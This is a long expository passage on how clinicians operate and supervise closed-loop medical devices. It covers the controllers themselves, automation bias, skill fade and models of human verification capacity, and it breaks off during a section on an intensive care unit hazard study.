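# Clinicians as Operators and Supervisors of Autonomous Medical Devices: The Skills and Training That Oversight Demands

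## What the devices do and what is left to the clinician

An autonomous medical device selects and carries out a clinical action, or issues a clinical decision, without a person approving each step. Some ventilators adjust their own settings as a patient's breathing changes. Some insulin pumps respond to a glucose sensor, and some surgical robots cut bone along a plan a surgeon has approved. A nurse or doctor still decides whether each device suits the patient, sets it up, watches it, and takes over when it can no longer do the job.

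Many of these machines are closed-loop devices, which measure a bodily variable and adjust treatment to keep it near a target. The approach dates from the 1950s, when researchers fitted an iron lung with feedback control to regulate the carbon dioxide in the patient's exhaled breath, according to *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* (von Platen, Pomprapa and colleagues, 2020). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now uses the term "physiologic closed-loop control device". Its non-binding advice to manufacturers, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), covers both the engineering and the people who use the devices.

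### A pump that controls blood pressure

Blood pressure often falls during major surgery, and low pressure is associated with kidney injury, heart injury and death. Anaesthetists counter it with a vasopressor, a drug that tightens the blood vessels. They usually use norepinephrine, which runs continuously into a vein at a rate that someone has to keep adjusting. In *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, Felippe, Dias and colleagues (2026) report that clinicians typically take more than two minutes to respond to a drop, and that patients on norepinephrine spend about half of their treatment time outside the intended blood pressure range.

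Rinehart, Desebbe and colleagues (2022), in *Systolic Arterial Pressure Control Using an Automated Closed-Loop System for Vasopressor Infusion*, gave this task to a computer in 12 patients who were having abdominal surgery. Their sensor was a catheter in the artery at the wrist, which fed a bedside monitor. Their control algorithm, the program that works out the dose, ran on an ordinary laptop. It compared the patient's systolic pressure (the peak at each heartbeat) with a target of 130 mmHg and sent a new rate to the actuator, the part that physically delivers treatment, in this case an infusion pump. The drug changed the pressure, the catheter picked up the change, and the cycle began again:

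*target → control algorithm → pump → patient → pressure sensor → back to the control algorithm*

A disturbance is anything else that pushes the pressure off target, such as bleeding, a change in the patient's position, or a dose of another drug. Von Platen and colleagues point out that clinicians seldom change a target once treatment is under way, so a controller mostly corrects for disturbances.

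Algorithms differ in how they turn an error into a dose. The crudest kind switches the drug on below the target and off above it, which makes the pressure swing. A proportional controller scales the dose to the error. Felippe and colleagues give the rule from one such system, which delivered the vasopressor phenylephrine:

*infusion rate (mL/h) = 3 × (10 − error)*

Here the error is the percentage by which the pressure stands above target, and the rate can never go below 0 or above 60. At target the pump runs at 30 mL/h. If the pressure falls 10% too low the rate doubles to 60, and if it rises 10% too high the pump stops. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller adds memory and anticipation:

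*rate = K₁ × (present error) + K₂ × (sum of past errors) + K₃ × (speed at which the error is changing)*

In this version the error is the target minus the measured pressure, and engineers choose the three constants. The second term keeps raising the dose as long as the pressure stays low. Rinehart and colleagues combined a PID controller with fixed rules that capped the infusion rate and how fast it could change.

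The device changed the rate a median of 4.8 times a minute, or more than 1,100 times over a typical four-hour run. This is far more than an anaesthetist could manage by hand while also looking after the patient. Systolic pressure stayed within 10% of target for 92.4% of the time and was below that range for 1.8%.

An algorithm's performance is limited by its sensor. Felippe and colleagues put the delay between a pressure change and a treatment effect at two to four minutes with an arm cuff that inflates once a minute, and at 10 to 30 seconds with an arterial catheter and a PID controller. Sensors can also fail in ways that look like normal operation. If the signal drops out, some systems keep using the last value they received. This is harmless for a few seconds, but during a longer gap the screen shows a steady reading while the patient's pressure goes unmeasured.

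When a device detects that it can no longer control treatment as intended, it switches to a reduced or manual mode, called a fallback mode. FDA gives the example of a drug pump whose sensor comes loose. The pump alerts the user and changes to open-loop delivery, continuing at a predetermined rate without reacting to the patient. The clinician must then respond to changes in the patient's condition.

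Trials so far support the claim that these pumps hold blood pressure more tightly than people do. Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings*, reviewed six randomised trials with a total of 215 patients. In the pooled trials that measured time in the target range, closed-loop control increased it by about 34 percentage points (95% confidence interval 20 to 47). The review found no significant difference in adverse events or length of stay in intensive care. Most of the trials followed patients for only a few hours, and 215 patients are too few to establish whether patients end up better off.

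### Levels of automation

A device's level of automation is how much of the sensing, deciding and acting it does itself rather than leaving to the clinician. *Recent advances in the technology of anesthesia* distinguishes a machine, which adds power but stays under its user's direct control, from automation, which adjusts its own output to reach a goal the user has set. An ordinary infusion pump is a machine in this sense, and a closed-loop pump is automation. Decision-support software falls between the two because it proposes a change and waits for a clinician to make it.

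| How the patient gets the drug | Who works out the dose | Who delivers it | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syringe | Clinician | Clinician | Reads the pressure, chooses a dose, injects it, checks the effect |
| Infusion pump at a set rate | Clinician | Pump | Reads the pressure and resets the rate whenever it drifts |
| Infusion pump with decision support | Software proposes, clinician decides | Pump | Accepts or rejects each proposal |
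| Closed-loop pump | Device | Device | Chooses the target, watches patient and device, steps in |
| Closed-loop pump that also sets its target | Device | Device | Judges whether the goal itself is right, steps in |

FDA already accounts for the possibility in the last row by asking manufacturers to state whether their device will determine the target as well as pursue it.

Going down the table, the clinician does less by hand and makes fewer decisions about dose, and the remaining work is harder to see. A nurse watching a closed-loop pump has to check deliberately how much drug the patient needs and whether the need is growing, which the nurse would have learned anyway by resetting a manual pump every few minutes. The same change can also help the clinician. *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems* presents it as a gain because the device takes over tasks that need much attention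 but little thought, which frees the clinician to plan the patient's care.

*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* explains that the international technical report IEC/TR 60601-4-1 classifies autonomy by who generates the options, who selects one, who executes it and who monitors the result. Surgical robotics has a simpler scale, from 0 (no autonomy) to 5 (full autonomy, with no surgeon involved). At level 1 the surgeon controls every movement. At level 3 the robot performs a whole task while the surgeon oversees it and can intervene.

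### Operator and supervisor

A clinician using a closed-loop pump has two jobs, operator and supervisor. The operator sets up the device, enters its targets and runs it. For the blood-pressure pump, this means choosing a target such as 130 mmHg, connecting the catheter and the drug line, checking that the signal is sound and starting the controller. The supervisor monitors the device, judges whether its behaviour suits the patient and intervenes when it does not, which may mean changing the target or stopping the controller and dosing by hand.

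Any transfer of control between device and clinician is a handover. FDA recommends that a device taking back control prompt the user to enter any treatment they gave in the meantime, because otherwise it cannot reliably enforce its limits on the total dose.

A mistake by the operator can become a problem for the supervisor. The pressure transducer, which converts the pressure in the catheter line into an electrical signal, has to sit level with the patient's heart. If it hangs 20 cm too low, the weight of the fluid in the line adds roughly 15 mmHg to the reading. The pump then displays an on-target 130 mmHg while it holds the patient at about 115, which is below the range that Rinehart and colleagues allowed. Every part is working correctly, but the controller is acting on a wrong reading. Rinehart's team repositioned the transducer during surgery when necessary.

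In ordinary care, the same nurse or doctor usually programs the device and supervises it, and FDA calls the person in either role the "user". One reason for combining the roles is staffing. Von Platen and colleagues connect the demand for automated ventilation with a shortage of intensive care staff, and a second person posted beside the machine would use up the time it saves. The roles also require the same knowledge, since whoever chose the target is well placed to notice when it is no longer appropriate. But sometimes different people hold them. A nurse who comes on shift takes over a device that a colleague set up, and a technician may have configured it before either of them saw it.

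Research trials often deliberately separate supervising the device from caring for the patient, which limits what they can show. In the study by Rinehart and colleagues, the principal investigator supervised the pump in every case while a different anaesthetist looked after the patient. Nobody had to override the device or use the backup pump. The researchers concede that an investigator's constant presence makes the result harder to apply elsewhere, but expect that education and practice will "easily resolve this limitation". Twelve cases with a dedicated supervisor do not test that expectation, because the usual user will have to watch the pump while doing many other tasks.

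### A broken part and a wrong action

The loose sensor described above is a component fault, which the device can detect. A well-designed device then alerts the clinician and switches to a fallback mode. The next few minutes are demanding, but the clinician knows that something has failed.

A device behaves inappropriately when its action is wrong for the patient at that moment, whether or not any component has failed. The difficult cases are those in which the device works as designed. Suppose a patient starts to bleed slowly inside the abdomen. The blood pressure dips, the controller adds norepinephrine, the vessels tighten and the pressure returns to 130. The bleeding continues, so the controller adds more. The pressure alarm stays silent because the pressure is normal. The patient needs blood or fluid and a surgeon to look for the source, but the pump measures only pressure and can deliver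 only one drug.

FDA notes more generally that a device that stabilises a variable can hide a deterioration the clinician would otherwise have noticed from an alarm or from having to keep raising the dose. The deterioration then shows in the infusion rate instead of the pressure. FDA therefore recommends that the display show how much drug the device is giving and has given, and that the device warn the user when it has run at its maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching the target.

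But a rising rate does not prove that the pump is wrong. *Comparison of Controller Logics for Automating Vasopressor Administration* notes that clinicians also give vasopressors to bleeding patients who respond poorly to transfusion, so the supervisor has to work out whether the pump is responding appropriately. *Automated hemodynamic resuscitation system for computer-controlled norepinephrine, vasopressin, and fluid therapy*, a September 2026 study of eight dogs, tested a controller that also estimates how much blood the heart is pumping and gives fluid as well as drugs. With this added sensing, such a device might respond to blood loss with fluid, but it could not find the bleeding vessel.

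A supervisor needs situation awareness to catch the bleeding in time, which means knowing the current state of the patient and the device and where both are heading. They also need a mental model, a working understanding of how the device selects its actions and when it will fail. A nurse who knows that the pump cannot distinguish blood loss from a deep anaesthetic will interpret a rising infusion rate differently from one who assumes the pump is managing the circulation.

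FDA makes recommendations on training and also asks manufacturers to plan for several ways automation can impair its users' performance, including loss of situation awareness, automation complacency, automation bias and skill fade. Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it usually works. Automation bias means following wrong automated advice, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Skill fade, which FDA calls skill degradation and others call deskilling or skill decay, is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. The way to detect it is to measure unaided performance, which is how well a clinician does the task with the automation switched off. One possible defence is a recency requirement, a rule that a person must have done a task recently to remain authorised to do it.

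### Devices in clinics in 2026

The blood-pressure pump is a clear example, but it is not yet a common product, and other devices are further along. MTEC's *Perceptive Medical*, a profile of one company developing such a controller, mentions the FDA's "breakthrough" designation, which eases dealings with the regulator, and preparation for premarket submissions.

Ventilation has some of the most automated equipment. Von Platen and colleagues describe two systems that were on sale by 2020. INTELLiVENT-ASV, from Hamilton Medical, measures exhaled carbon dioxide and blood oxygen and adjusts both the breathing support and the oxygen supply. SmartCare/PS, from Dräger, reduces support step by step until the patient can breathe alone. Other products control only the oxygen that newborns receive. In a review of 21 trials that von Platen and colleagues cite, automated systems shortened patients' time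 on a ventilator but had no strong effect on deaths.

Patients often operate automated insulin delivery systems themselves, at home. *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems* describes the FDA-approved "artificial pancreas" as semi-automated, so the wearer still does part of the work. Safety researchers have also studied an autonomous insulin pump for hospital use. In anaesthesia, FDA counts two functions as closed-loop control: adjusting anaesthetic gas according to its concentration in the patient's breath, and adjusting an intravenous anaesthetic according to the brain's electrical activity.

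Most surgical robots have little autonomy. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) graded the robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023, and *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* (January 2026) puts 86% of cleared robots at level 1 and 6% at level 3. Yet *Surgery 4.0* (August 2026) places three established treatments at or near level 4: laser surgery on the cornea, robotic milling of bone for an implant, and radiosurgery, which aims a planned dose of radiation at a target in the brain. In each, the clinician approves a plan and then supervises while the machine carries out the step that alters tissue. Much of the disagreement comes from whether the grade covers one step or the whole operation, since a robot that mills bone unaided scores high for the milling but low for the operation.

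Image-reading software mostly gives advice that a clinician checks. An exception is IDx-DR, which the US regulator authorised in 2018 to screen photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. It issues its result without a clinician interpreting the image. There is no treatment to watch or running process to take over, so clinicians have to supervise it by choosing which patients to test beforehand or by checking the results afterwards.

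The National Engineering Policy Centre's *Towards autonomous systems in healthcare* (2023), a British report that drew on interviews from 2021, stated that no healthcare system was operating autonomously and making informed decisions in complex environments. It described surgical robots and diagnostic software as tools whose output a clinician acts on. The finding about autonomy looks odd because closed-loop ventilators were already on sale by then, but the report concentrated on diagnostics, precision medicine, robotics and mobile apps.

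Since 2023, the FDA has issued its final guidance on closed-loop devices, further randomised trials of blood-pressure pumps have been published, and surgical writers have begun to classify a supervised machine step as a high level of autonomy. The older finding is better supported as a statement about how much of a patient's care the devices cover. When a ventilator manages oxygen and carbon dioxide, the clinician still manages the patient's circulation, and when a robot mills bone, the clinician still decides whether the patient needs the implant. The clinician now does this while also supervising the machine.

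## Theory: why automation can weaken the person who must supervise it

Handing routine work to a machine changes the person who remains responsible for it. Bainbridge (1983) gave this argument its standard form in *Ironies of Automation*, which is about operators in process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. The plant operators she described watched an automatic controller and took over when it failed. A nurse beside a closed-loop pump has much the same job.

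### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge argued that a designer who thinks of the operator as slow and unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator whatever remains. She called the result "an arbitrary collection of tasks" because nobody had chosen them to suit a person. With the blood-pressure pump, the controller makes the thousand or so small rate changes in an operation, while the clinician still has to handle loose sensors, hidden bleeding and unexpected reactions to the drug.

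Those small rate changes were also practice. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new level with few adjustments and have it settle smoothly, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when. An anaesthetist who has left the dosing to a pump for months may therefore dose like a beginner. If the pressure then swings, it is hard to tell whether the patient is unstable or the dosing is at fault.

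Knowledge fades without use, as manual skill does. People more easily retrieve what they use often, and Bainbridge thought that a working understanding of a process develops only through using it and seeing the results. Operators taught in a classroom without practical exercises have little to connect the facts to. Bainbridge also worried about the next generation, because most operators supervising automatic plants in 1983 had first run them by hand and relied on skills that their successors would never acquire. The same could happen on a ward where newly qualified nurses have only ever seen the pump do the dosing.

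Even a fully skilled operator needs to know what has been happening. Manual operators sometimes arrived in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. In that time they formed predictions and half-made decisions, which a screen of current readings does not supply. Someone who has to take over within seconds has none of this and must act on very little information.

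A takeover also tends to happen when something is already wrong. The operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but automation has reduced their skill and the emergency adds to their workload.

Bainbridge gave several reasons against asking the person only to watch and to call someone more expert when needed. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings does not help much, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. And if the computer decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the person cannot check each decision as it happens. They can only judge whether the overall result looks acceptable,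 even though the computer is there because human judgement was not good enough.

She also warned that a controller can "camouflage" a growing fault, as the pump does with a slow bleed. She advised that automatic systems should fail obviously and monitor the variables they control for unusual movements.

Her other remedies depended on how much time the operator would have. A process should stop automatically if it can do so safely, but an aircraft in flight and a patient's circulation cannot. For failures that leave some time to respond, she proposed a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where manual control is impossible. A crude simulator is enough to teach operators how a process behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she wanted training to cover general problem-solving strategies.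 She thought it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions didn't cover.

The final irony, as she called it, is that systems that almost never need help may require the most spending on training, because their operators don't get the regular practice that comes from working with a system that often needs help.

Bainbridge supported her reasoning with laboratory findings, but her short paper contains no measurements of operators losing skill over years of automated work. Some of the studies she cited also favour automation. In one cockpit simulation, pilots with a lot to do had better control with an autopilot, although manual control was better for a single simple task. In another, pilots dealing with an aircraft emergency reported planning further ahead when the autopilot was flying. Her claim was therefore about what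 the person loses, and she left open whether the whole arrangement is safer. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) used case studies from three fields to look for ironies on her list that had persisted three decades later.

### Losing track, deferring and losing competence

Suppose again that a patient is bleeding slowly while the pump holds the blood pressure at 130 mmHg. One nurse, busy with another patient, has not looked at the infusion rate for 40 minutes. A second nurse has seen the rate climb and assumes that the pump is handling it. A third has seen the rate climb and does not trust it, but has forgotten what a rising need for norepinephrine can mean, or no longer feels able to dose by hand. In each case, an observer would see that nobody intervened. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*,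 treat these as different problems, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

The first nurse has lost situation awareness. Human-factors researchers call this being "out of the loop", and a likely cause is the change from working something out to watching it. This nurse may be an excellent clinician, and needs information and time rather than a refresher course in pharmacology. The display and warning that FDA recommends would supply some of the information, and the pump could keep dosing while the nurse catches up. Another option is to leave the person more of the work. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved.

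Some experimental evidence supports leaving people more to do. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* and found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but worsened situation awareness and recovery when the automation failed. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they think differ in kind from simple systems. An intensive care unit is more like a complex workplace than a simple system, so the experiments give a reason to expect the trade-off there but cannot be used to predict its size.

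The second nurse has the information and the skill but is not using them. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish two forms of this failure: automation bias, which is triggered when the automation gives wrong advice, and complacency, which is revealed when it fails to give a needed alert. The nurse at the pump mostly faces the second, since the pressure alarm never sounds.

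Training does not easily remove the tendency to defer to automation. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found complacency and bias in experts as well as novices. It concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent bias. Complacency appeared when several tasks competed for people's attention, as they do on most nursing shifts. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful about training that exposes people to deliberate system errors so that they learn to recognise errors later. The two positions are compatible if such training reduces missed errors without removing the tendency to defer. Sterz and colleagues also point out that it is rational to attend to something else when a machine nearly always works, so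 people who are told to be more careful must act against their own experience.

The better-supported remedies change the task. Sterz and colleagues describe arrangements in which people form their own judgement before they see the machine's output, which seems to reduce its influence on them, although users like the system less. A closed-loop pump adjusts the dose without a clinician's judgement, so the idea needs adapting. A nurse could estimate how much drug the patient ought to need before looking at how much the pump is giving. Reducing the number of competing tasks would also help, but it would use up the staff time that the pump was supposed to save. A clinician who is both operator and supervisor may well also face what Sterz and colleagues call a role conflict, a clash between overseeing a system and using it for one's own purposes.

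Only the third nurse needs practice. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes reinstating the lost practice as the most straightforward remedy in principle. It also explains how deference can turn into lost competence. Each decision to leave a task to the machine may be reasonable, but after enough of them the skill is lost. A clinician who defers today may still be able to do the job, but may lose that ability after some years of deferring. If that happens, removing the cause of the deference will not bring the skill back.

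*AI as Teammate* also argues that this loss is easy to detect because test scores fall, but that is true only if people are tested without the device. Scores with the device running can stay high or rise while unaided performance declines. Gan and Gan recommend testing the same people on new cases with and without the device. Someone who does well alone but badly with a faulty device is probably deferring to it, while someone who does badly alone has a problem with competence. Neither test shows whether the person keeps track of a patient during a long, uneventful shift, because being tested prompts them to pay attention.

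### How to score a person who looks for errors

Gan and Gan model mathematically how competence fades in an organisation whose staff check work for errors with an automated checker that sometimes becomes unavailable. They call the staff's ability to detect a specified error without the checker "verification capacity". They quantify it with signal detection theory, a standard way of scoring decisions that people make on uncertain evidence.

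Suppose the person mentally scores each case by how suspicious it looks overall. Sound cases score 0 on average and faulty cases somewhat higher, but the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 1, so the groups overlap. The distance between the two averages is the person's sensitivity, written *d′*. Someone with a *d′* of 0 is guessing, and someone with a *d′* of 4 almost never confuses the groups.

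The person must also decide how suspicious a case has to look before they raise the alarm. Suppose they can afford false alarms on 5% of sound cases. On a normal curve this puts the threshold at 1.645. If their sensitivity is about 0.86, the average faulty case falls 0.79 short of the threshold and passes unnoticed. Only the more blatant ones exceed it:

*share of faulty cases above 1.645, when their average is 0.86 = 21.5%*

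If the same person now accepts false alarms on 20% of sound cases, the threshold drops to 0.84, which is just under the average faulty case:

*share of faulty cases above 0.84, when their average is 0.86 = 50.6%*

The looser threshold more than doubles detection, but it also raises more false alarms, because the person is no better at telling a faulty case from a sound one. Out of 1,000 cases with 10 faulty ones, the strict threshold catches about 2 of the 10 and raises about 50 false alarms. The looser one catches about 5 and raises about 198.

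A hospital could use this deliberately by telling staff to escalate anything doubtful and accept the extra work while an automated aid is out of action. Gan and Gan suggest this, and they treat delaying the decision or suspending the service as the extreme version. The approach suits a clinic that screens retinal photographs, where the work can wait until the next day. It suits an operating theatre less well, because falling blood pressure needs treatment within minutes and each false alarm distracts the team from the patient.

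A test of supervisors has to include cases where the device is right and count false alarms as well as caught errors. Otherwise, someone who objects to everything will get a high score.

### Why a better checker can leave weaker staff

Gan and Gan treat skill as a stock that drains and needs refilling. In each period, some of it disappears, and practice and training add some back:

*next period's skill = surviving share × present skill + new practice and training*

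In their main example, 85% survives from one period to the next. The periods are abstract and do not correspond to months or years. Practice means leaving some routine work to people, which is slower and handles less volume than full automation. The organisation chooses how much practice and training to provide, aiming to minimise the total of lost output, training costs and harm from missed errors.

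Detection depends on three sources of evidence, which add up as follows:

*d′² = basic evidence + staff skill + automated checker*

The basic evidence, which is what people without the specialist training would notice, contributes 0.25. The three checkers that Gan and Gan compare contribute 2.25, 6.25 and 16. When a checker fails, its contribution drops to zero. The simulated results below assume that false alarms occur on 5% of sound cases and that the checker has worked for a long time before it fails.

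| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Staff skill | Detection while it works | Detection when it first fails | Detection 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures are illustrative outputs from a computer model. Gan and Gan chose the loss rate, the costs and the strength of the checkers, and no hospital or other workplace has recorded such a fall. The table shows that a better checker can produce this pattern even when managers are careful and know that skill fades.

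The cause is that extra skill adds less to detection when the checker is stronger. Under the formula, if staff with the skill in the bottom row, 0.48, gained one more unit, detection would rise from about 21% to 37% with no checker and from about 53% to 64% with the weak checker. With the strong checker, it would rise only from 99.3% to 99.5%, because almost nothing is left to catch.

The extra unit is therefore still valuable in an emergency, but emergencies are rare. In the example, a working checker has a 3% chance of failing in the next period. When the gains are weighted by that chance, the unit adds more than 10 percentage points to expected detection in the next period with the weak checker and less than 1 point with the strong one. The organisation also considers later periods, but the result is similar. With the strong checker, it no longer makes sense to pay for much skill. The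 organisation cuts practice first, since practice costs more than the first hours of training, and keeps a little training. Staff end up with a sensitivity of about 0.86, the value that gave the 21.5% in the earlier calculation. People with no specialist training would catch 12.6%.

Even so, the organisation with the strong checker misses fewer errors overall, averaging 8.8% over a long history of working and failed periods, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weak one. It does worse only while the checker is down, when it misses 41.3% against 23.0%. The 21.5% detection rate is the lowest in the model because it follows a long period without trouble. Averaged over all the simulated failures, detection at the start of a failure is about 28%.

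An organisation might still choose to preserve its staff's unaided skill. Gan and Gan consider a rule that staff must always be able to detect at least half of the errors unaided. With the weak or intermediate checker, the rule adds no cost because the organisation already keeps that much skill. With the strong checker, it raises total costs by about 15%. A recency requirement is a simpler rule of the same kind, but it counts how often people practise rather than measuring what they can detect.

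The incentives get worse when someone else bears part of the harm. If an organisation with the intermediate checker pays for only 30% of the damage, it keeps a skill level of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and its chance of detecting the first failure falls from 50% to 23%. A hospital does not suffer its patients' injuries, so this case may be closer to its position than the one in the table.

An organisation's incentive to train can also be strongest after a failure has begun, when it is too late to prepare. Two checkers can each be unavailable 20% of the time, one in short, scattered failures and the other in long runs. With long runs, the first unit of skill is worth more than twice as much during a failure as before it.

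The model leaves out much of what a clinician at a closed-loop pump must handle. It begins when someone recognises that the checker has failed, but a pump that masks a bleed appears to be working. It measures whether errors are detected, not how long detection takes, and it does not cover the manual skill needed to take over dosing. Gan and Gan also exclude situation awareness and automation bias, so their result applies only to the third nurse.

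### Skill that must last until training takes effect

In the table, the organisation with the strong checker takes no more than ten periods to recover to within about 6 points of the one with the weak checker. That recovery depends on training that begins immediately and takes effect from the next period. Gan and Gan also work out what an organisation needs when training is slower.

Suppose that supervising safely without the device takes a skill level of 1, that 10% of skill disappears each period, and that training started when the device fails first counts four periods later. Staff must then manage the present period and the next three on the skill they already have. If they start at exactly 1, they fall short almost immediately:

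*1 → 0.90 → 0.81 → 0.729*

To have 1 left in the last of these periods, they need to start higher:

*starting skill = 1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.372*

*1.372 → 1.235 → 1.111 → 1.000*

A four-period delay gives an exponent of 3 because the four periods of work have only three intervals of decay between them, and the new training arrives in time for the fifth. In general, the organisation calculates the starting skill it needs by dividing the required skill by the surviving share once for each interval. With the 15% loss used in the table, the same delay would need a starting skill of about 1.63.

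A hospital that plans to retrain its staff if the pumps fail has therefore not met the requirement, however good the course is. In this example, it needs a margin of about 37% before the failure. Training already under way can replace the margin. For staff who start at 1, scheduled sessions that add 0.1 in every period exactly cancel the 10% loss and keep them at that level. Outside help or a quick repair shortens the delay. The margin also shrinks if doing the work by hand during the failure restores the skill, which seems likely for a task that nurses repeat many times a day.

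Nobody yet has good values to put into this calculation for a clinical skill. Gan and Gan propose estimating the loss rate from repeated unaided tests, but one test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases is too imprecise to detect the one-period loss in their example. A hospital would need longer intervals between tests, more cases or pooled results from many staff. It would also need separate values for each skill. Bainbridge emphasised the loss of fine manual control, while research that Gan and Gan cite found that unused cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones. If so, a clinician may still be able to adjust a drip competently after losing the ability to work out why the patient needs it.

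### Whether skill helps while the device works

The result in the table depends on an assumption that Gan and Gan call essential. Staff skill must improve detection while the checker works, not only after it fails. Otherwise, skill adds no detection during normal operation that a better checker could replace.

In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) assume the opposite. In the basic version of their model, a firm's system outperforms its workers, whose skill has value only when the system fails. They separate capability, meaning how good the system's output is when it works, from reliability, meaning how often it works. Reliability, unlike capability alone, changes how often the firm needs its workers as a fallback. They also find that keeping workers involved can be most worthwhile at intermediate reliability, because workers have nothing to stay ready for if the system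 never fails, and the firm gains little from a system that fails constantly.

The supervisor of a blood-pressure pump seems to need both kinds of skill. Dosing norepinephrine by hand adds nothing while the pump is dosing well, so it fits the account by Singh and colleagues. Recognising that a rising infusion rate may mean bleeding is useful while the pump is running, which fits Gan and Gan. That recognition would be less valuable if the pump could detect blood loss itself, and manual dosing would be less valuable if the pump broke down less often. A hospital that looks only at how rarely its pumps fail could therefore miss one of the two reasons its staff are getting less practice.

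In their formula, Gan and Gan also assume that people combine their own evidence perfectly with the machine's. Singh and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two alone, and a study in which radiologists gave too little weight to an AI system's predictions. If clinicians combine the evidence less well than the formula assumes, their skill adds less while the automation is working normally, and the case for maintaining that skill depends more on its value when the automation fails.

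Some devices may instead make expertise more valuable. One plausible example is the FDA-recommended display of the total drug given, which means little to a nurse who does not know how much the patient should need. Gan and Gan accept that human and automated checks can complement each other, and they suggest testing whether skilled people gain more from the device than unskilled people do. If so, the predicted loss may not occur. Their formula produces a similar exception when the limit on false alarms is below about 2.3% and the combined evidence is weak. This exception disappears once the checker catches at least half of the errors using only basic evidence.

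### Whether organisations really cut practice

The other assumption is that organisations respond to a better device by maintaining less skill. In Gan and Gan's model, managers choose to do this, foreseeing the loss and accepting it. Hospitals probably do not calculate in this way. But with a closed-loop device, clinicians get less practice as soon as the pump does the dosing, so their skill may decline unless the hospital decides to maintain it.

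Other models reach a similar outcome without a far-sighted manager. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), people delegate more when delegation gives better short-term results, and their skill grows through practice and decays through delegation. Performance can improve at first and later settle below the level people would have reached without AI, even when there is no conflict of interest. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) reaches a comparable result by assuming that skill rises with effort and falls at a steady rate. AI help reduces effort, so the long-term loss can outweigh the immediate gain.

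These models all assume that people lose skill when they stop practising, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. They can show what follows from that assumption, but not whether it holds for a particular clinical task. Gan and Gan cite evidence from airline pilots and from colonoscopy, where doctors' unaided detection fell after AI assistance arrived, but they concede that neither isolates the cause. They also give no example of a hospital that reduced training because a device had improved.

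Organisations can also resist this effect. Singh and colleagues list several methods already in use, including keeping some settings free of AI, requiring staff to complete a minimum number of unaided cases before they gain access to the system, and requiring them to commit to a judgement before they consult it. Gan and Gan acknowledge that successful training could reduce or eliminate the loss they predict.

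They propose a trial to test this. Teams would receive an automated checker in random order, and researchers would record how much each team practised and test its unaided detection before and after the checker arrived. Some teams, chosen by a separate randomisation, would also get extra training. If skill stayed stable while practice fell, the assumed decay would be too strong for that task. A hospital group that introduces closed-loop pumps ward by ward could make the same comparison if it tests nurses' manual dosing before the first pump arrives.

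## Hazard analyses and interviews in hospitals

The models of skill fade do not show which skills a particular clinician would lose by using a particular device. Finding out requires studying the work before the device takes it over. The SAM project did this in an English intensive care unit that treats about 1,300 patients a year. It studied infusion pumps that might one day manage intravenous drugs by themselves. The researchers interviewed 26 people, used three methods to analyse clinical scenarios at three levels of automation, and published their final report in 2022.

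### One patient, three pumps

The interviews centred on a 68-year-old with type 2 diabetes whose pneumonia has led to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patient needs insulin through a vein to control their blood sugar. Sujan, White and colleagues (2022), in *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, chose this case because people without clinical training also understand blood sugar, and because the protocol for controlling it is fairly simple. They described three versions of the treatment:

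| Task | Manual | Automated | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks before starting | Nurse checks about 70 pieces of information | Pump checks patient, nurse, prescription and syringe by barcode | Same as automated |
| Setting up | Nurse enters the programme and limits, then presses start | Pump programmes itself and starts without a final human confirmation | System also picks the protocol that best fits the patient's record |
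| Adjusting the insulin | Nurse reviews blood sugar results and changes the rate | Pump follows a pre-programmed protocol | Pump measures blood sugar continuously and changes the rate in advance, within preset limits |

The automated version prompts the nurse to intervene only if the patient's record contains a known reason the usual protocol may fail, such as steroid treatment.

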